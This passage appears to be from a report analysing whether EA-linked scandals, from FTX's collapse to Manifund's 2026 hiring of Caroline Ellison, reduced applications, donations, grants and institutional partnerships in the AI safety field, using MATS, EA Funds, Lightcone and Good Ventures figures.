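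The slowdown in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund is harder to interpret. The fund is part of EA Funds, so its link to the movement is more visible than MATS's is, and the slowdown is consistent with reputational harm. But 2022 was an unusual year for grant applications, because money was plentiful and the Future Fund had encouraged people to be ambitious. By the summer of 2023, a Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker was answering MATS scholars' questions about the fund's shortage of money, and people apply less to a fund they think has little to give. On the other hand, grantees who lost Future Fund money needed a new source, which should have pushed applications up.

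Applications to EA Funds as a whole grew by 10 per cent in 2023, compared with 77 per cent in 2022. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which are included in that total, grew by 27 per cent, so applications to the other funds together must have grown by less than 10 per cent. Those funds cover causes such as global health and animal welfare, to which ChatGPT drew little attention, but they had the same parent organisation and were exposed to the same scandals. The difference between the two growth rates is therefore a rough estimate of how much the AI boom added to grant applications, and it is far smaller than 269 per cent.

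That weakens the argument from flat numbers, which assumes that public interest turns into applications quickly and in proportion. Grant applications apparently did not follow public interest quickly or in proportion. Someone who first worried about AI in March 2023 would need time to learn the field before asking for a research grant, so the boom may not have reached the fund until 2024 or later. These figures are also uncertain, because EA Funds warned Li that it had compiled them quickly.

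To show that a scandal reduced applications, someone would have to count everyone who applied to any AI safety programme, counting each person once, and compare the total with a similar field that had no ties to EA. Programmes could produce that count by matching email addresses, but few suitable comparison groups exist. Without those figures, flat application numbers at one programme are better evidence of competition between programmes than of harm from a scandal.

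### Who applied

A scandal could change who applies without changing how many do. Applicants with doctorates might be the first to stop applying, because established researchers have more to lose than students from an embarrassing association. MATS has published applicants' education levels since summer 2024. The share with a doctorate or working towards one rose from 20 per cent that summer to 24, 27 and 28 per cent over the next three intakes.

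The share of applicants with doctorates then appeared to drop to 8 per cent in summer 2026, and MATS concluded that its applicants were gradually becoming less formally qualified. That conclusion is doubtful because the education levels for summer 2026 add up to only 75 per cent, compared with about 100 per cent for each earlier intake, so a quarter of applicants have no level on record. If many of them had doctorates, there may have been no drop.

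Data on admitted MATS scholars give limited evidence about the period closer to FTX's collapse. People with a doctorate or working towards one made up 23 per cent of scholars in summer 2023 and 28 per cent in winter 2023–24, a difference of three or four people in groups of about 60. This gives no sign that academics were leaving, but MATS chose these scholars from a much larger pool and could have kept the share steady even if fewer academics had applied.

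Mentors' ratings have the same weakness. MATS (2026) analysed its last five intakes and found that mentors gave fellows from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26 average scores of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10, and rated between a quarter and a third of each intake as high quality. These ratings start well after the events of 2022 and 2023, and a programme that accepts about one applicant in 15 can fill its places with strong people even if it has lost many strong applicants.

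The harassment scandals allow a better comparison, because reports of sexual misconduct in EA circles would probably put off women more than men, whereas ChatGPT attracted both. Male applicants could therefore serve as a comparison group, and a fall in the share of women among applicants after February 2023 would be a warning sign.

MATS did not ask applicants about gender in summer 2024, and its published figures start the following winter. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, women made up 24 per cent of applicants who gave their gender in winter 2024–25, then 27, 29 and 31 per cent in the next three intakes. ARENA's latest round had 10 women among 29 participants, up from six among 27 in the round before. So women's share was rising in both programmes by 2026, but it may have fallen in 2023 and recovered since. The gender figures also leave out between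 38 and 46 per cent of MATS applicants in each intake.

None of these figures shows how applicants first heard of AI safety. This matters because the scandals should have done the most damage to recruitment through EA. If the number of applicants who came through EA groups, conferences or friends fell in 2023 while the number who came through news reports and YouTube rose sharply, the total would hide the loss. The share from EA would also be misleading without the underlying numbers. If 60 of 100 applicants came through EA one year and 150 of 500 did the next, the share would fall from 60 to 30 per cent even though more people came through EA.

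In summer 2026, MATS asked applicants how long they had been involved in AI safety, and 1,235 gave answers it could convert into years. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* used the answers only to test whether experience helped people get in, and found that it helped slightly. The same answers could show how many of these applicants entered the field each year. If fewer had started in 2023 than in 2022 or 2024, despite the interest ChatGPT created, that would suggest the scandals had kept some newcomers away. But the data would leave out anyone who had already found a job or given up by 2026.

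### The 2026 scandals

Application figures do not yet cover most of the scandals of 2026. MATS took applications for its autumn programme from 12 May to 7 June, after a former CEA employee published her account of harassment but before Manifund hired Caroline Ellison and the Trump administration attacked EA. MATS expected at least as many applicants as for its summer programme. MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives the programme's dates, 28 September to 4 December, but not the number of applicants.

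Even when MATS publishes the number of applications for its autumn intake, it will be difficult to compare with earlier figures. According to MATS, that intake was the first under a new schedule of three programmes a year, so people have more chances to apply and less reason to hurry. MATS also added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations, which will have attracted applicants who would not have applied before. The new schedule could therefore have lowered the number of applications, and the new tracks could have raised it, regardless of what people thought of EA that spring.

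## Funding lost with FTX and donors who stopped giving

AI safety projects lost money when FTX failed, regardless of their reputations. The Future Fund stopped paying its grants, and the administrators of FTX's bankrupt estate later demanded that grantees return money they had already received. Fewer ordinary donors gave after November 2022, and in 2024 the field's largest donor stopped funding several kinds of work. Reputation may have played a part in both the drop in ordinary donors and the largest donor's withdrawal.

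### The Future Fund's grants

The Future Fund made around $100 million in grants across all its causes, according to the EA Forum's page *Future Fund*. The staff's resignation letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), did not include a total for the promised grants that would go unpaid.

It is uncertain how much of this was unpaid AI safety money. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts the fund's grants only up to August 2022 and warns that the figure may be too high if many of them went unpaid. An overestimate for 2022 would also exaggerate any fall in 2023. If the fund had awarded a project $1 million but paid only $400,000 before the collapse, a chart of awards would show funding falling by $1 million the next year, although the project's income fell by only $400,000. The project would have planned to spend the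 other $600,000 but never received it.

Future grants were a much larger loss. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, written in 2023, estimated the loss at an average of several hundred million dollars a year relative to what people had expected a year earlier. That figure covers every cause EA supports, and it depends on earlier beliefs about Bankman-Fried's wealth. Without the fraud, his fortune might never have looked so large, so charities would not necessarily have received hundreds of millions more.

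Other donors replaced some of the money. The best-documented case is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, the AI Alignment Forum and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. In its December 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone thanks the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb for giving $1 million each in 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander for $100,000. McCaleb also began making larger grants through his Navigation Fund, one of the new donors mentioned in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. Lightcone's annual spending still fell from about $8 million to about $3 million.

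### What the bankruptcy estate reclaimed

A bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover payments the company made before it failed and use the money to repay creditors. Some AI safety grantees therefore risked having to return money they had already spent.

| Recipient | FTX money at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, UK and US | $26,786,503 | Repaid everything received in 2022 |
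| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | The estate sought a subpoena for information in October 2023 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | Returned about half |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | No published total | Returned everything |
| Manifold Markets and Manifund | At least $1,508,000 demanded | Unresolved in September 2026 |

The largest settlement involved Effective Ventures (EV), the pair of charities that then housed CEA and Giving What We Can. Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that the two charities had together paid the estate an amount equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Britain's Charity Commission later gave a much lower figure, $4,246,503, for the UK charity. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, thought in *habryka's quick takes* that this conflicted with Robinson's total. The Commission's figure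 seems to be only the UK charity's share, because it is $22,540,000 less than Robinson's total and the US charity had asked the bankruptcy court to approve a settlement of about $22.5 million.

EV said it had already secured the settlement money and that none of its projects would have to contribute more. The settlement therefore hurt those projects less than its size suggests, though whoever supplied the money could otherwise have spent it on grants. EV's projects also covered many causes, so it would be wrong to count the whole $26.8 million as a loss to AI safety.

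Lightcone had spent almost all of its FTX grants by the time the exchange collapsed. It offered the estate about $700,000, a large part of what it had left, but the estate refused and sued. According to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone eventually returned about half of the grant money and spent the equivalent of another 15 per cent on legal fees. On grants of $4 million, that comes to roughly $2 million returned and $600,000 in fees. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the case.

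Jaan Tallinn and SFC, an organisation linked to his Survival and Flourishing Fund, provided $1.7 million towards the settlement. Most of this was an advance on future grants. Tallinn would pay Lightcone only half of what his fund's advisers recommended until he had withheld $1.29 million. If they recommended $1 million a year, Lightcone would lose $500,000 a year for more than two and a half years. A grant that FTX made in 2022 could therefore still reduce a project's income in 2025.

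FTX's suit against Manifold Markets and Manifund has lasted longer. In March 2022, Manifold, a prediction-market company, applied to the Future Fund for $500,000 to set up the charity that became Manifund. According to Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, FTX sued Manifold in 2024 for $508,000. In July 2025, FTX added Manifund to the complaint and raised its demand to "no less than $1,508,000". The case was still open in September 2026, when Manifund drew attention to it by hiring Ellison.

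The demand is about a quarter of the $6 million that Manifund moves in a year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. But Manifund passes most of the money it receives to other projects, so a judgment for the full amount could be harder to pay than you would expect from that fraction.

Not every inquiry led to a repayment. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX wanted details of payments to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, and of any contracts. The motion said the centre had received $6.5 million, but a subpoena only demands information, so this figure doesn't show how much the centre lost. BERI, which supports university researchers working on existential risk, returned all its FTX money. A reader called this a good decision both ethically and strategically.

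The FTX estate's deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees were probably safe after that unless the estate had already filed a complaint or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. In the two years before that, a cautious board had reason to hold back money in case the estate asked for it. A list of settlements would not show any work the board postponed as a result.

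### Small donors after November 2022

The anonymous forum user who charted participation in EA in October 2023 also looked at EA Funds, which pools donations for several causes. From the platform's opening in 2017 until December 2022, more people donated each month than in the same month a year earlier. The number of donors was about 10 per cent below its 2022 level at the start of 2023 and about 20 per cent below by September, when it was the lowest since November 2020.

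December is normally the busiest month for charities. Over the previous five years, EA Funds had on average 36 per cent more donors in December than in November, but in 2022 it had only 6 per cent more. If 100 people gave in November, one would have expected 136 in December, and 106 gave:

106 ÷ 136 = 0.78

December therefore had about 22 per cent fewer donors than usual, given the number in November. If FTX had already put some people off in the second half of November, the full loss was larger. But Giving What We Can paused its seasonal campaigns during the same weeks, which may also have reduced donations to related funds.

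The amounts donated fell too, but much of that fall came before the scandal. In the first nine months of 2023, EA Funds received 23 per cent less than in the same months of 2022 and 57 per cent less than in those of 2021. Setting the 2021 amount at 100, the 2023 amount was 43, and the 2022 amount was:

43 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 56

Donations had already fallen by about 44 per cent between 2021 and 2022, before anyone had reason to suspect FTX. Falling share and cryptocurrency prices are a likely explanation, since 2021 had been an unusually good year for both donors' investments and EA Funds. The number of donors kept growing throughout those nine months of 2022, so the average gift must have shrunk. The amount donated is therefore poor evidence about reputation, and the number of donors is better because it started to fall only after the collapse.

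New giving pledges fell further. The anonymous author found that Giving What We Can received about 70 per cent fewer new pledges each month in 2023 than in 2022, excluding January, when pledges were down by 80 per cent. Giving What We Can ran a New Year pledge drive in 2022 and apparently did not repeat it in 2023, so January pledges would have fallen even without a scandal.

Li projected a smaller fall of 44 per cent for the whole of 2023, after a 22 per cent rise in 2022. This is compatible with the 70 per cent fall in the first nine months only if pledges recovered late in the year. For example, if 60 of every 100 pledges in 2022 came in the first nine months, a 70 per cent fall would leave 18 in the same months of 2023. The last three months would then have to bring 38, almost as many as the 40 a year earlier. That could have happened, because pledges were already depressed in the last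 weeks of 2022. Li's method may instead have overestimated pledges for 2023.

Few pledges lead to donations for AI safety, because pledgers can choose any effective charity. In 2022, about 35 per cent of the money donated through Giving What We Can came from people who had not pledged. A fall in pledges also takes years to have its full effect, since a student who pledged in 2023 may not have much income until 2030.

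### Donors across the sector

Li's figures for the whole effective-giving sector look far less alarming.

| Measure, effective-giving sector | 2022 | 2023, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of donors | −7% | −4% |
| Money from small donors | −13% | +24% |
| New pledges | +7% | −28% |

The number of donors fell more in the year of the collapse than in the year after it. One would expect the opposite if the scandal had caused a lasting exodus. Together, the yearly changes left the sector with about 11 per cent fewer donors in 2023 than in 2021 (0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89), but they gave about 8 per cent more (0.87 × 1.24 = 1.08).

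Limits in the data make this less reassuring. The 2022 figures include the first giving season after FTX's collapse, when many annual donors decide on their giving. Some of the 7 per cent may be due to the scandal, but Li's annual totals cannot show how much. Her small-donor category excludes Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund but includes some fairly large donors, so a few of them could account for much of the 24 per cent rise. Li also included one large programme that did not let her publish its figures.

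The sector can still serve as a rough comparison group for EA Funds, because all these organisations faced the same markets and inflation, but some had much weaker public links to Bankman-Fried. One for the World, which asks people to give 1 per cent of their income to fight extreme poverty, was on course to gain 3 per cent more new givers in 2023 than in 2022. EA Funds lost 10 to 20 per cent of its monthly donors, while the sector lost 4 per cent of its annual donors. The gap of 6 to 16 percentage points is a reasonable first guess at what EA Funds lost because of its closer association with the movement.

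This is only a guess, because the organisations differed in other ways. EA Funds relied more on people already in the movement, and it lost promotion when its sister organisations communicated less publicly. If its donors were also more likely than a poverty charity's donors to work in technology, layoffs and falling share prices would have hit them harder.

### Lost donors and donors never gained

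EA Funds publishes how many people gave each month but not how many of them had given before, so outsiders can't tell whether the decline came from existing donors stopping or from fewer new ones starting. The anonymous author asked for this breakdown and for the share of existing Giving What We Can pledgers who had stopped keeping their pledge.

Losing existing donors affects a project's budget sooner than failing to attract new ones. A donor who cancels a standing gift of $100 a month reduces next month's income, while someone who would have discovered EA Funds in 2023 but never did mostly reduces the budgets of later years. As with newsletter subscribers, departures would suggest disillusionment (or, for donors, money trouble), but a shortage of newcomers could result from the pause in campaigns alone.

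Even a list of people who stopped giving would not show how much funding AI safety lost. A donor who leaves EA Funds may start giving directly to a research group, or through a newer platform such as Manifund, in which case AI safety loses nothing. Measuring the loss would require following the same donors across several organisations. Charities seldom share the records needed for this, so a survey of lapsed donors would be easier.

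### Small donors and the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund is the most important of the EA Funds for AI safety. It raised $1.3 million from January to August 2023 and another $875,000 in September, which was 40 per cent of the nine-month total. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that the fund manager Linchuan Zhang wrote that September that the fund was $450,000 a month short. Donors may have given more that month because the shortage had become public. If so, some were still willing to give substantial sums to an EA-branded fund ten months after FTX collapsed.

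Lost donors can explain only part of the shortage. If the fund's income fell by 23 per cent from 2022, like that of EA Funds as a whole, it would have received about $2.82 million without that fall ($2.175 million ÷ 0.77). The loss would be roughly $650,000 over nine months, or $72,000 a month, which is a sixth of the reported gap. A return to 2021 levels would have added about $320,000 a month and closed most of the gap, but most of the fall from 2021 happened before the scandal.

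Small donors also supply a small share of AI safety money. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the field received $111.2 million in 2024, of which the Long-Term Future Fund spent about $4 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million. If half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from individuals, as in 2022, and a fifth of that had disappeared because of FTX, the field would have lost about $500,000 a year, less than 0.5 per cent of its funding. However, the fund specialises in small grants to individuals, some of whom have nowhere else to apply.

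EA Funds is now closing the Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will focus on technical AI safety and AI governance, support related work such as forecasting, and have a full-time team. The old fund relied partly on people with other jobs, such as Habryka, who spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on it while running Lightcone. About three quarters of the old fund's grant money already went to AI safety in 2024 ($4 million of $5.4 million).

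EA Funds' stated plans concern staffing and focus, which is enough to explain the change, since the fund had come to spend most of its money on one subject. The change also removes a term associated with longtermism, which weakens the link to Bankman-Fried, but an organisation that mainly wanted to escape the scandal would be unlikely to have left the new fund inside EA Funds.

### Total AI safety funding

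Grant totals show no lasting shortage of money for AI safety as a whole. The estimated total rose from $111.2 million in 2024 to roughly $550 million in 2025. That fivefold growth is unreliable, but even if half of the 2025 total were double counting, the remaining $275 million would still be more than twice the 2024 total. A full-year figure for 2026 is not yet available.

Doubt about which Future Fund grants arrived makes 2022 harder to compare reliably with 2023. So does the timing of grants, because Open Philanthropy often awarded several years' money at once. In 2021, for example, it awarded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million over five years. An annual chart shows the whole sum in 2021 and nothing for the next four years, although the centre could spend $2.2 million a year. Two or three such grants could make funding appear to crash or boom in a field that received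 about $100 million a year.

Forecasts of the total have been unreliable too. One forecast posted with *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put annual funding at $189 million, including $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that had received a very large cryptocurrency donation. The person who compiled it immediately doubted that the institute would spend nearly that much. Someone who used the forecast as the counterfactual for 2024 might blame FTX for a $78 million shortfall that existed only because the forecast was too high.

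Growth in total funding is also weak evidence about how any single project fared, because most of the money came from Coefficient Giving. A project that Coefficient Giving would not fund had much less money to compete for.

### Good Ventures leaves some fields

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one of its main areas. It still planned to increase its giving overall. The foundation said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin", and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders believed in and had time for. It added that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work, and it did not mention reputation.

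Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the decision on the EA Forum in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* and apologised to the affected grantees. He did not list the fields, but a reader named work on wild animals, invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have moral status). Berger confirmed that some of the cuts were in AI. He also called the field's dependence on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

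Moskovitz then spent hours answering questions under the post. Habryka guessed that the founders wanted to avoid projects that would hurt their public image or were "weird" in a way that caused them other problems. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, but that in his view such projects "impose costs on the movement/EA brand and not just us personally". He gave the example of digital minds, a topic he feared would make people think AI safety was about conscious robots turning on humanity.

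After many readers took this as an admission that the cuts were about public relations, Moskovitz withdrew it. He said he had meant to endorse the broader part of Habryka's guess. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame for why we're focusing", and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as tighter limits for him than money. His comments are therefore consistent with Good Ventures' official explanation, but they also show that a grant could use up his limited time partly because he had to defend it.

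### How much of this came from FTX

Moskovitz connected FTX with his own reputation. When readers discussed whether having more donors would spread the blame for unpopular grants, he replied that having FTX as another funder had not protected him. To outsiders, he wrote, "I'm just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'". This is direct evidence of spillover, since Moskovitz had no part in Bankman-Fried's fraud but felt that people held it against him.

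He did not say he cut anything for this reason, and his other examples had different origins. He worried about retribution for his political giving. People in San Francisco disliked him for supporting a controversial district attorney, although the only connection was a 2019 grant to a group that later backed the man. He had also never been convinced that insect welfare deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs.

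He also had a more specific objection to funding the rationalist community. He thought its habit of judging ideas apart from their social consequences made room for people with fringe opinions, and he did not want to find out that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. One reader assumed he meant guests at Manifest, a conference held at Lightcone's venue. A donor could have made the same decision even if FTX had never existed.

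Another commenter saw a problem with attributing the cuts to bad press. Most of the negative coverage over the previous year had concerned FTX, billionaire philanthropy and the movement's work on existential risk from AI. Good Ventures kept funding the AI work, and the fields it left had attracted little coverage. If Moskovitz had mainly wanted to escape the scandal's publicity, AI safety would have been an obvious thing to cut. Moskovitz replied that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations, meaning that fewer projects give critics fewer targets. That would explain why he cut small, strange fields and kept the ones he cared about most.

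FTX probably also influenced the decision through money. Moskovitz wrote that when FTX appeared, it felt as if the movement was finally getting several large donors. After it disappeared, he "became quite fixated" on the lack of others. He also saw the movement become less appealing to other funders, which he thought was related to its expansion into increasingly unusual causes. Moskovitz was well placed to know that donors were staying away, but he named none who had left and did not blame the fraud for their reluctance.

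Good Ventures partly reversed its withdrawal in October 2025, when it became willing to fund work on digital minds again and to consider more proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and in broad thinking about humanity's future. Berger's organisation did not expect this to change much in practice, because it was already working with other donors. The reversal came three years after FTX's collapse and is at least as consistent with a shortage of attention as with a recovered reputation.

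### Lightcone's missing funders

Lightcone is the rationalist project with the clearest loss. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* reports that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it, and that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for projects that did almost any rationalist community building. Habryka attributed this to the risk to Moskovitz's reputation. He said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

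Eli Rose, one of those staff, had worked on several grants to Lightcone and partly supported him in a comment under the appeal. Rose wrote that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. But he also wrote that Good Ventures made its decision before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue its support, and that he was not sure what Open Philanthropy would have decided. Lightcone therefore lost the chance of a grant of unknown size.

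Open Philanthropy was already ending some of its support for Lightcone a year before Good Ventures' announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory projects and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Habryka recalled that Open Philanthropy's staff had seemed to think his work on grantmaking systems for other donors was a waste of time and money, which is a judgement about the work, not its image.

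Personal disagreement may also have mattered, since few foundations would feel obliged to support a severe critic. In the discussion of the 2024 decision, Habryka told Moskovitz that he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". The exchange stayed polite, and Moskovitz accepted that they both wanted a wider range of donors.

Lightcone's appeal gives a rough breakdown of its losses by cause, and does so more clearly than any other single project's record. In 2022 its three main funders were the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Habryka treated each as about a third of its funding. Lightcone lost the Future Fund's third when FTX collapsed, and Open Philanthropy's third after Good Ventures' decision. Half of the remaining third went towards repaying Tallinn's advance for the FTX settlement.

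| Share of 2022 funding | What happened to it | Route |
|---|---|---|
| One third | The Future Fund closed | Money lost with FTX |
| One sixth | Tallinn withheld it to recover his advance | Money lost with FTX |
| One third | Good Ventures stopped accepting recommendations | Reputation and other reasons |
| One sixth | Still available | – |

By this estimate, Lightcone lost half of its former funding because FTX went bankrupt, and at most a third because anyone was concerned about reputation. The share lost through association with FTX would be smaller still if Open Philanthropy would have reduced its support anyway, or if Moskovitz's discomfort came from the rationalists' own guests and arguments.

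The loss also changed how other grantees behaved, although the size of this effect is unknown. Habryka told Moskovitz that people at Open Philanthropy and elsewhere had become wary of work Moskovitz might dislike. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, said he had not intended it and promised to try to reduce it. If a researcher drops an unusual proposal because the largest donor might find it embarrassing, the lost work does not appear in any funding total.

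## Partners and universities that withdrew

AI safety projects depend on universities that house them, conferences that feature their work and companies that use their research. When one of these partners leaves and publicly says why, researchers don't have to infer the reason from donor or newsletter subscriber numbers. Few partners have done this. Each case can establish that a scandal led one partner to leave one project, but not how often this happens.

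The fullest and most recent case began in September 2026, when Manifund announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda.

### What Manifund had to lose

Manifund matches donors with small projects and keeps 5 per cent of the money for its costs. In its regranting programme, donors provide budgets for individuals, many of them employees of AI companies, who choose grants on their own judgement. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and the programme's budget since 2023 totalled $5.2 million.

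These sums are small beside Coefficient Giving's, but they often arrive first. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant, Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety. Manifund chose this example while asking for donations, so it doesn't show how a typical grant turns out. But it suggests that projects too new for a large foundation to have noticed would suffer most if Manifund closed.

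Manifund also runs Mox, a four-storey workspace and events venue in San Francisco. Mox had 183 members in March 2026 and had housed 15 private offices in its first year, according to Manifund's *The Fox Says* (2026). It also hosted side events for EA Global. Nineteen partner organisations, including MATS and the research groups Redwood Research and GovAI, could send their staff to work there for free. The list of these partners is a starting point for finding out which ones left after September.

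### From "Carol" to CEA's refusal

Ellison left prison in January 2026 after about 14 months of a two-year sentence, according to The Block. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, liked her old blog and invited her to the Manifest 2026 festival, where she asked about joining his team. She began a work trial on 13 July and a full-time job on 10 August. Until 11 September, Manifund's users knew her only as "Carol".

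In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Chen explained the hire by saying that he believed in redemption and felt indebted to the FTX Future Fund, which had given his first company its seed money. He also praised Ellison's skills, citing a tool she had built that found several wrongly recorded transactions in Manifund's database, worth five or six figures. He apologised for the pseudonym as a "minor deception", though he still endorsed having used it, and acknowledged that some donors and partners might now be "skittish". Ellison wrote that she completely understood why people might not want to work with her.

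Hostile comments began the same day. Cate Hall wrote that the hire showed "truly terrible judgment" and would probably harm many other EA organisations as well as Manifund. Another commenter thought most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else.

Robinson, the head of CEA, then published a statement. He had run the American half of CEA's parent charity during the FTX crisis, and he thought the movement had trusted people too easily and too fast. He wrote that he believed in second chances, but that Ellison had gone from prison for financial crimes to a job with influence over charitable money before she had earned anyone's trust. He also thought Manifund had not earned enough trust to vouch for her. He said CEA would not give Manifund a platform through its programmes, such as recruiting booths at events, for the foreseeable future.

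Austin Chen replied that CEA's actions were "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its staff's lives harder. He said Manifund, which had two full-time staff and moved about $10 million in a year, was a very small part of EA.

### What followed

On 23 September, Protos reported "catastrophic fallout" and said Chen was openly wondering whether the hire could force Manifund to close. The only concrete loss in that report is CEA's refusal. Recruiting booths matter less to an organisation with two staff than to a training programme that needs hundreds of applicants. The refusal may have harmed Manifund more by encouraging others to stay away.

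CEA is the only partner, donor or regrantor publicly known to have withdrawn. Coefficient Giving had never given Manifund a grant, so it had no support to withdraw. Manifund kept operating, and Chen later advertised a gathering at Mox for 20 and 21 November. On 23 November, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) still described Ellison as a recent addition to Manifund's administrative staff.

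Ellison's position was less settled than that suggests. In a later discussion of the FTX estate's lawsuit against Manifund, Chen said he was considering a large personal donation to help resolve it. He was fairly open to returning the full FTX grant if that allowed Manifund to work with Ellison in a role the community endorsed, though this also depended on her plans. He worried that most people would still refuse to collaborate, but at least one critic had given him some reason to think otherwise, so he set up a public poll to find out.

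Manifund had little money in reserve, according to the same comments. It held $6 million to $8 million, but most of that sat in donors' accounts or belonged to particular projects. Chen put its unrestricted money at about $400,000, enough for three to six months. A 5 per cent fee on $10 million of annual donations brings in $500,000, so Manifund would lose $100,000 a year if donations fell by a fifth. Losing three office tenants at Mox would cost about the same. Mox expected revenue of $1.4 million in 2026, with 35 per cent, or $490,000, coming from offices. That is roughly $33,000 for each of 15 offices.

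If Manifund closed, it would still be hard to blame the hire alone. If $400,000 lasts three to six months, Manifund was spending between $67,000 and $133,000 a month more than it took in. Chen attributed this mainly to Mox. Mox's March forecast implied a monthly gap of only $8,000 to $33,000, depending on whether one uses its projected costs for the year or its expected steady costs of $150,000 a month. Tenants and members who left after 11 September could have widened the gap, but so could slower growth than the venue's managers had hoped for. The lawsuit, in which the estate demands almost four times Manifund's unrestricted money, could also close Manifund, whoever works there.

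### How to measure the loss

By September 2026 Manifund had funded nearly 500 projects with almost $20 million, according to Protos. It publishes its grant data and finances, so outsiders can compare its activity before and after the announcement. New deposits would reveal a loss of donations much sooner than monthly grant totals, which could hold steady for a long time. At Manifund's old rate of $10 million a year, $6 million to $8 million is enough for seven to ten months of grants. If most of that money is available for grants, Manifund could keep up this rate well into 2027 even if donors had stopped sending money on 11 September.

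Because Ellison's hire was secret at first, the effect of the scandal can be separated from the effect of her work more easily than usual. She worked at Manifund for 60 days before the public knew. If deposits held up from 13 July to 10 September and then fell, the news would be a more likely cause than anything she did to the platform.

The figures would also need a comparison group, because donations to AI safety were probably about to change anyway. Early in 2026, Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* described expectations of large donations to charities linked to EA. Manifund's deposits could therefore rise after the scandal and still be lower than they would have been without it. Another platform that makes small AI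 safety grants would be the fairest comparison, unless Manifund's donors moved to it. The gap between the two platforms would then exaggerate Manifund's loss, because the other platform would gain what Manifund lost.

### A scandal of Manifund's own making

The cause of CEA's withdrawal is much clearer than the causes of the declines after FTX. CEA named the decision it objected to and acted within two weeks. Nothing like the release of ChatGPT happened at the same time to obscure the effect, and CEA announced no measures against other AI safety groups during that period.

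Robinson's reasons also show that he was judging Manifund by its own conduct, so this was not spillover, at least for CEA. He wrote that a recent fraud conviction would rule someone out of a finance job at CEA "regardless of any reputational considerations", and that Manifund's decision itself disappointed him, not only its effect on CEA's work. Other people committed the original fraud, but Manifund chose to employ one of them and hid her identity from its users for two months.

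This limits what we can infer about FTX from the case. An AI safety group that had only accepted a Future Fund grant in 2022 had made no comparable choice, and a partner could keep working with it without appearing to approve of fraud. The case shows that an organisation at the centre of the movement will drop an AI safety project over conduct it considers reckless.

Partners might also have had older doubts about Manifund. One critic compared the hire with Chen's earlier decision to invite the political commentator Richard Hanania to Manifest. Chen found some of Hanania's posts inflammatory and distasteful, but felt "somewhat vindicated" by his later support for EA causes. A donor who left in September could have objected to both decisions, so an exit survey would need separate questions about each.

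The closest thing so far to the wider harm that Hall predicted is bad publicity. Jacob Davis's article in Jacobin, which argues that EA has become mainly a way to fund its own subculture, opens with a photograph of Ellison leaving court. His main evidence is Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025, of which nearly $490 million out of roughly $840 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI, and about $150 million to global health. None of this involves Ellison, and he could have made the same argument if Manifund had hired someone else. But his readers see a picture of a convicted fraudster before they read about the movement's AI safety funding, and they will include people who might have worked with some other project.

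### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, 15 months after its founder and director, Nick Bostrom, apologised for his racist email. The institute had done some of the earliest academic work on the dangers of advanced AI, so its closure is the field's most prominent loss of a university home. People on the EA Forum immediately asked whether the email had contributed.

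According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, stopped it from hiring or raising money from 2020 onwards. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The freeze began more than two years before Bostrom's email became public and before FTX collapsed, so neither event can have caused it.

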